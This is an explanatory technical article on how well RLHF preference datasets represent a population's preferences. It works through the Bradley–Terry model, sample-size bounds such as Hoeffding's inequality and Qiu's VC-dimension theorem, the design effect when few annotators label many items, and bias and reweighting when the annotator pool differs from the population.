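# Whether randomly sampled human comparisons represent a population's preferences, and how the choice of comparisons shapes the learned reward

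## What is a preference dataset, and what would make it representative?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to give answers closer to what people want. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The record of these choices is the preference dataset. A statistical model fitted to this dataset gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward. The dataset is the only source of information about people's preferences in this process, so if the choices in it differ from those the wider population would have made, the language model may learn to give answers that the population does not prefer.

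### From a prompt to a tuned model

Developers collect comparisons because people find them easy to give. Writing an ideal answer takes time and skill, and it is hard to capture tone or politeness in one correct example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version of the procedure that most later work follows. They turned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, into a series of models called InstructGPT. First they hired about 40 contractors to write answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next they showed contractors between four and nine machine-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked for a ranking, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and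 a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they used an algorithm called PPO to make the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the model trained in the first step. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of an entry in such a dataset, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on the output of many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The entry contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected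 one, but not the reason for the choice, which may have been the answer's accuracy, its length or its caveat.

Small errors in the reward can have large effects on the tuned model. In the idealised solution of the last step, the tuned model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^5, about 148. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors which look minor when developers fit the reward can grow once they optimise against it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward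 model. The contents of the dataset still matter, because, as Liu and colleagues show, the method rests on the same assumption about how rewards turn into choices.

### How rewards turn into choices

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. A query is a pair of alternatives, and an annotator is a person who picks one of them. Authors define alternatives differently. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats a prompt and response together as an alternative, because the reward model has to score any such combination. When the prompt is fixed, an alternative is a response.

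If r(x) is the reward of alternative x, the model gives the probability that x beats y as

1/(1 + e^-(r(x) - r(y))), which equals e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

The second form is easier to work with. Each alternative has a strength e^r, and x wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Equal strengths give an even chance. With strengths of 10 and 1, a reward gap of ln 10 or about 2.3, the stronger alternative wins 10 times in 11. With strengths of 100 and 1, it wins 100 times in 101. As the gap widens, the probability approaches 0 or 1 without reaching either. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by convention, and they shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

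*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1928. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from axioms of choice in 1959. In RLHF, developers start with the choices and use the model to find the rewards that would have made those choices most probable.

### The definition

When comparisons come from one person, or from many people who share the same rewards, there is a true reward function to learn. But people differ, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives a clear account of what a dataset should look like when they do. In its model, there is an infinite space S of possible alternatives, and the dataset contains a finite set M of them. Each annotator i has a personal reward for every alternative and chooses between x and y by the Bradley–Terry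 model, picking x with probability p_i(x ≻ y). The same person may therefore answer the same query differently on different days, especially when the two rewards are close. The population preference probability p*(x ≻ y) is the average of p_i(x ≻ y) over all annotators, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator picks x.

A preference dataset starts with a list of queries that includes every pair in M at least once. For each query, an annotator drawn uniformly at random makes one choice. The learning algorithm receives the pairs and the choices, but no information about who made them. The observed proportion p_D(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons of x and y in dataset D that x won. The dataset is representative if p_D(x ≻ y) = p*(x ≻ y) for every pair in M.

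Procaccia and colleagues need this condition to study whether the learned reward changes when a near-copy of an existing response is added to the dataset. In a real sample, two responses that everybody values equally can have different win-loss records by chance, and that alone might change the reward. In a representative dataset, any change comes from the learning rule. They justify the assumption by the law of large numbers, since observed proportions approach the true probabilities as the number of queries grows. They add that with a small sample one would not want the reward to stay the same, because comparisons involving the near-copy provide new information.

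Assuming perfect data is reasonable when proving that a learning rule fails, because more data will not fix a rule that fails on perfect data. A proof that a rule works under the same assumption is less useful in practice, because the rule may still perform poorly on an ordinary sample. The law of large numbers also applies to each pair of responses separately, so each pair must be compared many times to estimate its probability accurately. Ten thousand comparisons spread over ten thousand different pairs give only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate any of the probabilities well.

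### A population of three types

For one of their proofs, Procaccia and colleagues constructed a small population that illustrates the definition. It has three types of people, and there are three alternatives, a, b and c. Each type assigns a reward of ln 100 to its favourite, ln 10 to its second choice and ln 1, which is 0, to its least favourite. The order rotates from type to type.

| Type | Share of population | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) |
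|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| 2 | 30% | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| 3 | 30% | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

The strengths are 100, 10 and 1, so the probabilities for each type are simple fractions. Take a against b. People of type 1 pick a with probability 100/110, or 10/11. Type 2 does so with probability 10/11 as well, and type 3 with probability 1/101. Weighting by the shares gives

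p*(a ≻ b) = 0.4 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101 = 0.364 + 0.273 + 0.003 = 0.64.

For b against c, types 1 and 3 favour b and type 2 strongly favours c:

p*(b ≻ c) = 0.4 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101 + 0.3 × 10/11 = 0.364 + 0.003 + 0.273 = 0.64.

For c against a, types 2 and 3 favour c and type 1 strongly favours a:

p*(c ≻ a) = 0.4 × 1/101 + 0.3 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 10/11 = 0.004 + 0.273 + 0.273 = 0.55.

A representative dataset for this population would show a beating b in 64% of their comparisons, b beating c in 64%, and c beating a in 55%. No single Bradley–Terry model can produce this cycle, because a would need a higher reward than b, b a higher reward than c, and c a higher reward than a. Each type has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the types are combined.

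### Why no real dataset meets the standard exactly

If n annotators compare x and y once each, the observed proportion is a whole number of wins divided by n. In the example, p*(a ≻ b) is 7103/11110 in lowest terms, so a dataset can match it only if the number of comparisons of a and b is a multiple of 11,110. Even with 11,110 comparisons, the probability that a wins exactly 7,103 of them is less than 1%. The probabilities in this example are fractions because the rewards are logarithms of whole numbers. If the rewards were random real numbers, the probabilities would almost always be irrational, and no finite dataset could match them.

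A pair compared only once never meets the standard, because its observed proportion is 0 or 1 and Bradley–Terry probabilities are always strictly between the two. Such a pair can also leave the fitting without a solution. If x beat y in their only comparison and neither appears anywhere else, the data become more probable the more x's reward exceeds y's, so no finite gap fits best. Procaccia and colleagues include a penalty on large rewards in the standard method, partly to guarantee that a solution exists.

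One comparison per pair is close to normal practice. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, unusually has four labels for each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. The training set in *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of the four, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

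How bad this is depends on what counts as an alternative. Procaccia and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote descriptions of Paris that emphasized romance, art or food. The model then played three types of annotator, with the same 40/30/30 split and rotation of tastes as in the table above. Each of the 1,000 comparisons used two new descriptions. If each text is an alternative, there are 2,000 alternatives and almost two million possible pairs, of which 1,000 were compared once and the rest never, so the data are far too sparse. If each topic is an alternative, there are only three, and each pair of different topics was compared about 220 times, which is a reasonable amount of data. For practical use, the paper suggests grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one alternative. This requires deciding which responses are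 similar, and people may care about a difference that the clustering ignores.

So exact equality is an idealisation, and the practical question is how far p_D lies from p*.

### Three ways to fall short

The observed proportions can be off for three separate reasons, and more labels of the same kind help with only one of them.

A preference dataset can be unrepresentative because it contains too few comparisons. If one random person from the three-type population compares a and b, b will win 36% of the time. The result depends partly on who is asked and partly on chance in that person's answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reported significant disagreement between labellers who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and a second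 dataset of human scores and found that the typical annotator, not just a few unreliable ones, treats similar prompts inconsistently. Errors of this sort average out as independent comparisons of a pair accumulate. The formal procedure draws a new person for each query, but the 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking all come from the same person, so they are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found comparisons from the same ranking so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as if they were separate.

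The comparisons may come from the wrong people. Suppose recruitment misses type 3 but samples the other two types in their correct ratio of four to three. The share for a over b then settles at 0.91 instead of 0.64, and the share for c over a settles at 0.40 instead of 0.55, which reverses the majority between a and c. Further labelling only makes these wrong figures more precise. The definition of a representative dataset doesn't rule out this error, because Procaccia and colleagues treat the annotators as the population. A dataset could represent the preferences of InstructGPT's 40 contractors perfectly and those of other people poorly.

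*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field mostly treats each label as a random draw from the whole population, often without noticing that this is an assumption. It also models annotators who sometimes flip a coin to save effort. If one label in five were a coin flip, the expected share preferring a over b would drop from 0.64 to 0.61, however many labels were collected. Outsiders can seldom check any of this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic details as fine as PRISM's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), no open model as of 2026 has fully open human preference data released together with the methods used to collect it. The book also says that the balance between human and machine-generated preferences used for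 the latest models is unknown.

Finally, pairs or responses may be missing. If nobody compares c with a, there is no observed proportion for that pair, which is why the formal setup requires every pair at least once. A Bradley–Terry model still gives an estimate for the missing pair. If a beats b 64% of the time and b beats c 64% of the time, a model fitted to those two proportions without any penalty implies that c beats a only 24% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. Responses outside M are a larger gap of the same kind. Dai and Fleisig contrast RLHF with an election, where theorists usually assume that voters rank every candidate on a short list. In RLHF, each annotator sees a tiny part of an infinite space, but developers still expect a score for every response that the language model might produce, even to prompts that no annotator has read.

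## How many comparisons are needed before the sample matches the population?

Even if developers draw a new person at random from the target population for every comparison, chance alone can make the sample differ from the population. Even with this sampling, closely estimating the population's preference probability for every pair in a set of 100 responses takes millions of comparisons. Finding a ranking that agrees with people almost as often as the best possible ranking takes far fewer, but that ranking may still put some pairs in the wrong order.

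### Why each comparison behaves like a coin flip

A recorded choice depends partly on who happens to answer and partly on chance in that person's answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's inconsistency by giving each annotator a fixed utility for every response and adding a random error to each utility when the annotator compares two responses. The annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability that the annotator picks x over y.

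When we count wins, the two sources of randomness can be treated as one. Before an annotator is drawn, the probability that x wins is the population average, p*(x ≻ y). A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so this probability describes it completely. A new person answers each comparison, so the outcomes are independent, and the number of times x wins in n comparisons follows a binomial distribution with success probability p*(x ≻ y).

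In the three-type population from the previous section, the variance of a single choice between a and b is p*(1 - p*), or 0.231. Disagreement between the types accounts for 0.170 of this and inconsistency within each person for 0.061. This split affects the distribution of the count of wins only when the same people answer repeatedly. If each answer comes from a different person, the distribution is the same whether everybody picks a 64% of the time or 64% of people always pick a and the rest never do.

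Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only these pairwise population probabilities as input, so the merging loses nothing they need. A developer who wants separate rewards for separate groups does lose information, because the count of wins for a pair reflects only the average. Liu and colleagues argue that the central statistical challenge with diverse annotators is deciding what to estimate, such as an average utility or one specific to a subgroup or a person.

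### How far off a single pair can be

The standard error of the observed proportion, which is its typical distance from p*, is √(p*(1 - p*)/n). For a against b, it is 0.096 with 25 comparisons, 0.048 with 100 and 0.024 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The error is largest when the population splits evenly, when it equals 1/(2√n).

Errors of this size can reverse a majority. In the example, 55% of the population prefers c to a. If 25 people compare the two, the sample shows a majority for a when c wins 12 times or fewer, which has a binomial probability of about 31%. For a against b, where the population splits 64 to 36, the chance of a wrong majority is only about 8%. Reducing that chance to 5% for c against a takes about 275 comparisons.

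The mistakes can also hide the cycle in the population's majorities. If 25 people compare each pair, all three majorities in the sample are correct about 59% of the time. About 26% of the time, only the majority between c and a is reversed, so a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, as if the population had one consistent ranking.

The standard error depends on p*, which developers don't know. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds whatever p* is. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the general form, for sums of independent variables that stay within fixed limits. If a win for x counts as 1 and a loss as 0, it becomes

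Pr(|p_D - p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(-2nε²).

To keep this probability below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 comparisons. With that many comparisons of one pair, the observed proportion has at least a 95% probability of being within five percentage points of the true one. The lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory* give the margin for errors in one direction only, also with 95% probability. It is 0.39 for a sample of 10, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000.

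Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For an evenly split pair, the usual normal approximation to the binomial gives about 385 comparisons, roughly half as many as Hoeffding's inequality gives. But Hoeffding's bound holds at every sample size, including far out in the tails, which matters when there are many pairs.

An error of 0.05 in a probability causes a larger error in the reward when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With only two responses and no penalty on large rewards, the fitted reward gap is ln(p/(1 - p)), where p is the observed proportion. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the gap by 0.20, but moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the gap by 0.75. With the tuning strength from the previous section, τ = 0.1, the smaller change would multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about 7, and the larger one by about 1,760. A dataset can therefore be within 0.05 of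 the population's proportion on every pair and still give a poor estimate of the reward gap when one response is a clear favourite.

### Matching every pair at once

The more pairs a dataset has to match, the more likely it is to miss some of them by chance. With 100 alternatives there are 4,950 pairs, so if each has up to a 5% chance of missing its target, we should expect up to about 250 misses.

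The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total risk at δ, developers can allow each of the m(m - 1)/2 pairs a risk of δ divided by the number of pairs. Putting this smaller risk into Hoeffding's formula gives

n ≥ ln(m(m - 1)/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons for each pair.

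With ε = δ = 0.05, the running example needs 958 comparisons for each of its three pairs, or 2,874 in all. With 100 alternatives, each of the 4,950 pairs needs 2,440 comparisons, or about 12 million in all. The total grows quickly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of m, while the number of comparisons per pair grows slowly, with the logarithm of m.

A less cautious calculation, using the normal approximation for evenly split pairs, lowers the requirement from 2,440 to about 1,950 per pair, which still comes to almost 10 million. That total covers only 100 responses to a single prompt, while the MultiPref dataset has about 42,000 labels across all its prompts.

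### Choosing the pairs at random

So far every pair has received the same number of comparisons. Developers may instead choose pairs at random. Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which each query consists of two randomly sampled responses, although their formal setup also requires every pair to appear at least once.

Random draws meet that requirement slowly. Suppose there are 4,950 pairs and developers make 4,950 draws, each equally likely to select any pair. The chance that a given pair never comes up is (1 - 1/4950)^4950, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. So about 1,820 pairs never come up, roughly the same number come up once, and the remaining 26% come up more than once.

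Covering the rest takes much longer, because draws increasingly go to pairs that the dataset already contains. When only one pair is missing, finding it takes 4,950 draws on average. When two are missing, finding one of them takes half as many. Adding up all the stages gives 4,950 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/4950), or about 45,000 draws. By then the dataset has an average of about nine comparisons per pair, but only one for the last pair drawn.

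When the number of comparisons is very large, the unevenness matters little. Getting at least 2,440 comparisons for every pair, with 95% probability, takes about 13 million random draws, compared with 12 million planned ones. Choosing pairs at random is mainly a problem when data are sparse, as they usually are in practice.

### When agreement on average is enough

A reward model for 100 responses gives each one a score, which puts them all in a single order. It can't match the observed proportion for each of the 4,950 pairs independently, so many sampling errors can't show up in the result. The sample may therefore only need to show which of the available orders agrees best with the population.

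*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) develops a general theory of this kind that covers juries, legislatures and company boards as well as language models. In each case there are too many people and questions to ask everyone about everything, so a decision rests on the opinions of some people about some questions.

Qiu calls each question an "issue". In the binary version of the theory, an issue has two possible outcomes, so for preference data an issue is a query and its outcomes are the two alternatives. A probability distribution over issues serves as the query distribution, representing each issue's importance and determining how often it enters the sample. The sample consists of individual-issue pairs. For each pair, an issue is drawn at random, then a person, and the dataset records that person's answer to the issue.

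The collective decision is a list of answers, one for each issue, but only some lists are allowed. Qiu calls the set of allowed lists the candidate space. For a national budget, it might contain only combinations of projects that the country can afford together. For a language model, it contains the patterns of choice that some version of the model could produce. For a reward model over a finite set M, the candidates are rankings of M, ignoring ties.

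Qiu scores each candidate in two ways. Its sample utility is the share of recorded choices it agrees with. Its population utility is the probability that it agrees with a random person on an issue drawn from the distribution. Qiu's individuals have fixed opinions, whereas annotators in the Bradley–Terry model can be inconsistent. But the calculation uses only the probability of each answer to each issue, so it does not distinguish inconsistency within a person from disagreement between people, as was the case for a single pair.

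If someone fixes a single ranking before seeing any data, 738 comparisons are enough to estimate its population utility to within 0.05 with 95% probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies because the ranking's agreement with each recorded choice is either 1 or 0. The number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how many responses the ranking contains, because only one average is being estimated.

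A learning algorithm picks its ranking after seeing the data, and *Some Statistical Learning Theory* warns that the simple bound doesn't apply to a rule chosen using the sample. There are about 9 × 10^157 rankings of 100 responses, and some will match the sample unusually well by luck. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every ranking at once.

The union bound can provide this for a finite number of candidates, which here are rankings instead of pairs. *Learning via Uniform Convergence* derives a required sample size of ln(2H/δ)/(2ε²), where H is the number of candidates. For rankings, H is m!, the number of ways to order m alternatives. The table compares this sample size with the number needed to match every pair, using ε = δ = 0.05 for both.

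| Alternatives | Pairs | Comparisons per pair to match every pair | Total to match every pair | Total to estimate every ranking's average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 958 | 2,874 | 1,097 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,500 | 67,500 | 3,759 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,440 | 12.1 million | 73,486 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,363 | 1.7 billion | 1.2 million |

With 100 alternatives, the weaker goal takes less than 1% of the comparisons, or about 15 per pair on average. It also doesn't require every pair to appear in the sample.

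### Qiu's theorem

Counting candidates doesn't work when there are infinitely many, as there may be when the issues include every possible pair of responses. Qiu therefore measures the richness of the candidate space by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers.

With three alternatives a, b and c, the pairs ab, bc and ca have eight possible combinations of winners. Only six are consistent with a ranking, because the other two are cycles. Rankings can produce all four combinations of winners for any two of the pairs, so their VC dimension is 2.

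A short proof in *Semantic Sort* (2013) extends this to any number of alternatives. Each alternative is represented as a point, and each pair as a line between two points. If the lines form a loop, the answers could rank each alternative above the next all the way round, which no ranking can produce. If there is no loop, every possible set of answers fits some ranking. At most m - 1 lines can connect m points without forming a loop, so the VC dimension is m - 1. For 100 alternatives it is 99, whereas it would be 4,950 if every pair could have any answer regardless of the others.

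Let d be the VC dimension of the candidate space and N the number of sampled comparisons. Qiu's theorem for binary issues states that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the sample utility and population utility of every candidate differ by at most ε, provided that

N ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The theorem assumes that draws are independent and that issues come from the same distribution that defines population utility. The candidate space must be fixed in advance, and the formula is useful only if d is finite. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant c, so it shows how the required sample size grows but can't be used to calculate it. The figures in the last column of the table come from counting rankings instead.

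Qiu describes this part of the work as applying techniques well known in other fields. *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* (Shafer, 2021) gives a sharper version from statistical learning theory, in which the required sample size is proportional to d, without the extra log d. It also gives a matching lower bound, so in the worst case a richer set of candidates needs more data.

The proof reduces the case of a divided population to that of a single person. If the population were one person with fixed opinions, each candidate would be either right or wrong on each issue, so the task would be ordinary classification and the standard VC bound would apply. To account for disagreement, Qiu replaces each issue with two copies, one for each answer. In the running example, the query a against b becomes one copy on which everyone picks a, with 64% of the query's weight, and another on which everyone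 picks b, with 36%. A candidate has to give the same answer on both copies, so its sample and population utilities don't change, and neither does the VC dimension. The standard bound therefore applies to the enlarged set of issues, and hence to the original population.

The theorem leads to the rule of choosing the candidate that agrees with the most recorded choices. Qiu calls this majority vote, although it doesn't take a separate majority on each issue. With probability at least 1 - δ, the chosen candidate's population utility is at most 2ε below that of the best candidate in the candidate space. The factor of two appears because the utility measured on the sample may be up to ε too high for the chosen candidate and up to ε too low for the best one.

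RLHF developers fit Bradley–Terry rewards instead of using this rule. Those rewards may produce a different ranking, and Qiu's result doesn't cover the fitting step. Qiu also leaves computational complexity to future research. Complexity is a serious obstacle for rankings. Ailon (2010) explains in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* that finding the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences is NP-hard even when the answer for every pair is known, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

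Qiu extends the generalisation result to issues with more than two outcomes, using any bounded score for how well a person's ordering matches a candidate ordering. When there are finitely many issues and nothing is known about how they relate, the required sample grows in proportion to the number of issues. The score depends only on the two orderings, so this version doesn't bound errors in the size of reward gaps either.

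### What the average leaves open about single pairs

Population utility is an average over queries, so a ranking can have a good average and still be wrong on particular pairs. For example, in the three-type population, if each pair is equally likely to be the query, the ranking (a, b, c) agrees with 57.6% of people's choices. The next best are (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), with 51.6% each, and the worst is (c, b, a), with 42.4%.

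With 1,097 comparisons and ε = 0.05, the chosen ranking is guaranteed to be at most ten percentage points below the best, which excludes only the worst of the six rankings. The actual result would probably be better, because the bound is conservative. But guaranteeing the best ranking by this method takes about 3,050 comparisons, slightly more than the 2,874 needed to estimate all three pairs to within 0.05. The large saving for long lists of responses doesn't carry over to a short list with several rankings of similar quality.

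Even the best ranking puts a above c, although 55% of people prefer c to a. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities in the cycle, and contradicting only the narrowest one preserves the most agreement. More data will only make the algorithm more likely to choose this ranking. The observed proportion preferring c to a would settle at 55%, so the counts would still show the majority that the ranking overrides.

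In a longer list, a small average error can still mean that many responses are misplaced. Suppose 100 responses have a true order and the chosen ranking gets 5% of the pairs wrong, or about 250. The average response is then between 2.5 and 5 places from its correct position, by an inequality that Ailon uses to compare rankings. With 1,000 responses and the same error rate, it is between 25 and 50 places away.

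If developers want responses to land, on average, within a fixed number of places of their correct rank, the share of pairs they can get wrong shrinks as the list grows. Ailon studies a setting in which every pair has one fixed answer, and shows that the VC bound for uniformly drawn pairs can't guarantee this accuracy with fewer comparisons than there are pairs. Ailon's algorithm needs far fewer because it uses earlier answers to choose the next pairs.

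The average also depends on the query distribution. A pair that makes up one query in a thousand can change a candidate's utility by at most 0.001, however strongly people feel about it. The guarantee applies only to queries drawn in the same proportions as the sample, so it offers little protection if the tuned model often has to choose between such responses.

Real reward models also have to score responses outside M. If a reward model could rank unlimited responses in any order, its VC dimension would be infinite, and no sample would be large enough for the theorem. The guarantee holds again if the form of the reward links the scores of different responses. Liu and colleagues describe a reward that is a weighted sum of numerical features taken from a language model. If the features are fixed, the VC dimension of the resulting choices is at most the number of features, however many prompts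 and responses there are. That number is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. But as Liu and colleagues note, developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, which changes the features too, so the set of possible rankings is much richer than these figures suggest.

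## What if the annotators are few, or are not drawn from the population?

The sample sizes in the previous section are for the case where a different person labels each comparison. Developers usually hire a limited pool of annotators and give each of them many queries. Even if the pool is a random sample of the population, its labels carry less information about the population than the same number of labels, each from a different person. If the pool differs systematically from the population, that causes a separate error, whose size depends on how uneven the recruitment is and how much people disagree.

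### When each person answers many queries

Someone who dislikes long answers will tend to reject them across queries, so we learn less about the population from ten of this person's choices than from one choice by each of ten people. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to Kish (1965).

The design effect applies to quantities averaged over queries, such as the share of recorded choices that a given ranking agrees with. Score each choice as 1 if it agrees with the ranking and 0 if it doesn't, and let σ² be the variance of a score. Suppose k people each answer b randomly drawn queries. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same person, which is also the share of the variance that lies between people. The sum of one person's b scores has variance bσ² from the individual scores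 plus b(b - 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Different people answer independently, so the sum over all k people has k times this variance. Dividing by (kb)² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/(kb)) × (1 + (b - 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance that kb independent labels would have. The second is the design effect, and dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose 40 people each answer 250 queries, giving 10,000 labels. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so the effective sample size is about 740. The table shows the effect of dividing the same 10,000 labels among more people.

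| People | Labels each | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 743 | 113 |
| 400 | 25 | 4,545 | 1,064 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 8,333 | 4,167 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The higher value of ρ comes from the three-type population. People of type 1 agree with the ranking (a, b, c) about 94% of the time, and people of types 2 and 3 about 34% of the time. These differences account for 35% of the variance in the scores. A real dataset covers many prompts on which people differ less sharply, so its ρ is probably lower.

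Extra labels from the same people soon add very little. As b grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which is 800 for 40 people and a ρ of 0.05. The 40 people would have to supply about 60,000 labels to match 790 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same variance formula to preference judgments and finds that a target at or above this kind of ceiling can't be reached. These figures are approximate, because the design effect corrects only the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is a heuristic.

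Real annotators can differ a great deal. In the benchmark that *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses, three people judged the output of several language models on 290 items. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and differences in item difficulty for only 7.3%. When each annotator was left out in turn, a different model came first in two of the three cases. The paper calculates that 27 annotators would give acceptable reliability, but that three never would, even with 500,000 sentences. Pairwise comparisons cancel out an annotator's general generosity, since it raises the scores of both responses, but they are still affected by a preference for one style of answer.

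For a single pair, asking the same people again helps even less. Suppose the population splits evenly between x and y, and each person always gives the same answer. With 40 randomly chosen people, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 0.08, however often they answer. Repetition helps slightly when people are inconsistent. In the three-type population, the standard error for a against b is 0.076 if 40 people answer once each. It falls towards 0.065 as they repeat the comparison, and lowering it further requires more people.

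Uneven workloads make a pool of annotators effectively smaller. For *WebGPT* (2021), an early OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, 56 contractors provided the human data, and the busiest five supplied about half of it. If each of those five did a tenth of the work and the other 51 shared the rest equally, the limit on precision would be the same as for about 18 people with equal workloads. Any less even split would make the equivalent number of people lower than 18.

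### When the pool differs from the population

More labels don't remove the error from a biased pool, as the earlier example without type 3 showed. To calculate the error, divide the population into two groups. Let π be the first group's share of the population and q its share of the labels, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that members of the two groups pick x over y. The population preference probability is πp₁ + (1 - π)p₂, but the observed proportion converges to qp₁ + (1 - q)p₂. The difference is

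bias = (q - π)(p₁ - p₂).

If recruiters reach members of the two groups at rates s₁ and s₂, then q = πs₁/(πs₁ + (1 - π)s₂). The bias disappears if the rates are equal. Otherwise, it is zero on pairs where the groups have the same preference and largest where they disagree most strongly.

Suppose half the population is young and half is old. Young people pick x 70% of the time and old people 20%, so the population preference probability is 0.45. If recruiters reach young people at three times the rate of old people, young people supply 75% of the labels. The observed proportion converges to 0.575, which wrongly makes x look like the majority choice. The standard error around this wrong value is about 0.05 with 100 labels from different members of the pool and about 0.005 with 10,000, but even unlimited labels from the pool would leave a bias of 0.125. A random sample of 16 people from the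 whole population would typically be off by about the same amount.

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can reweight the labels. Each label gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the labels, here 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for young annotators and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for old ones. The weighted proportion converges to 0.45. When training a reward model, developers can multiply each comparison's contribution to the Bradley–Terry fit by its label's weight.

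Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no annotators, such as type 3 in the earlier example. This problem becomes more common as developers try to match more traits, because the combinations of age, sex, education and region soon outnumber the annotators.

Large weights also increase the variance of the estimate. With 1,000 independent labels, the weights of 2/3 and 2 reduce the effective sample size to 750. If old people had supplied only 50 of the labels (5%), each of those labels would need a weight of 10. The estimate would depend heavily on them, and the effective sample size would fall to 190.

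The most serious difficulty is that annotators may differ from other members of their own group. Suppose old people who do paid tasks online pick x 50% of the time, compared with 20% for old people in general. Reweighting by age then lowers the estimated proportion who pick x from 0.65 to 0.60, but the true proportion is 0.45. Nobody could detect the remaining error from the records alone.

Recorded traits sometimes explain little about how people rate responses. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested whether six traits of people in the PRISM dataset, including age, education and politics, were linked to how they used its rating scale. The only link that survived a correction for multiple tests was with gender, which explained 1.8% of the variance in people's baseline scores. This analysis concerns how generously people score, so it doesn't rule out larger differences in which response they prefer.

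### Who the annotators have been

Early RLHF projects recruited for skill and for agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), partly selected people who agreed with the researchers' own labels. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. These rates don't measure how well the contractors represent anyone else, since a pool of like-minded people would agree even more often.

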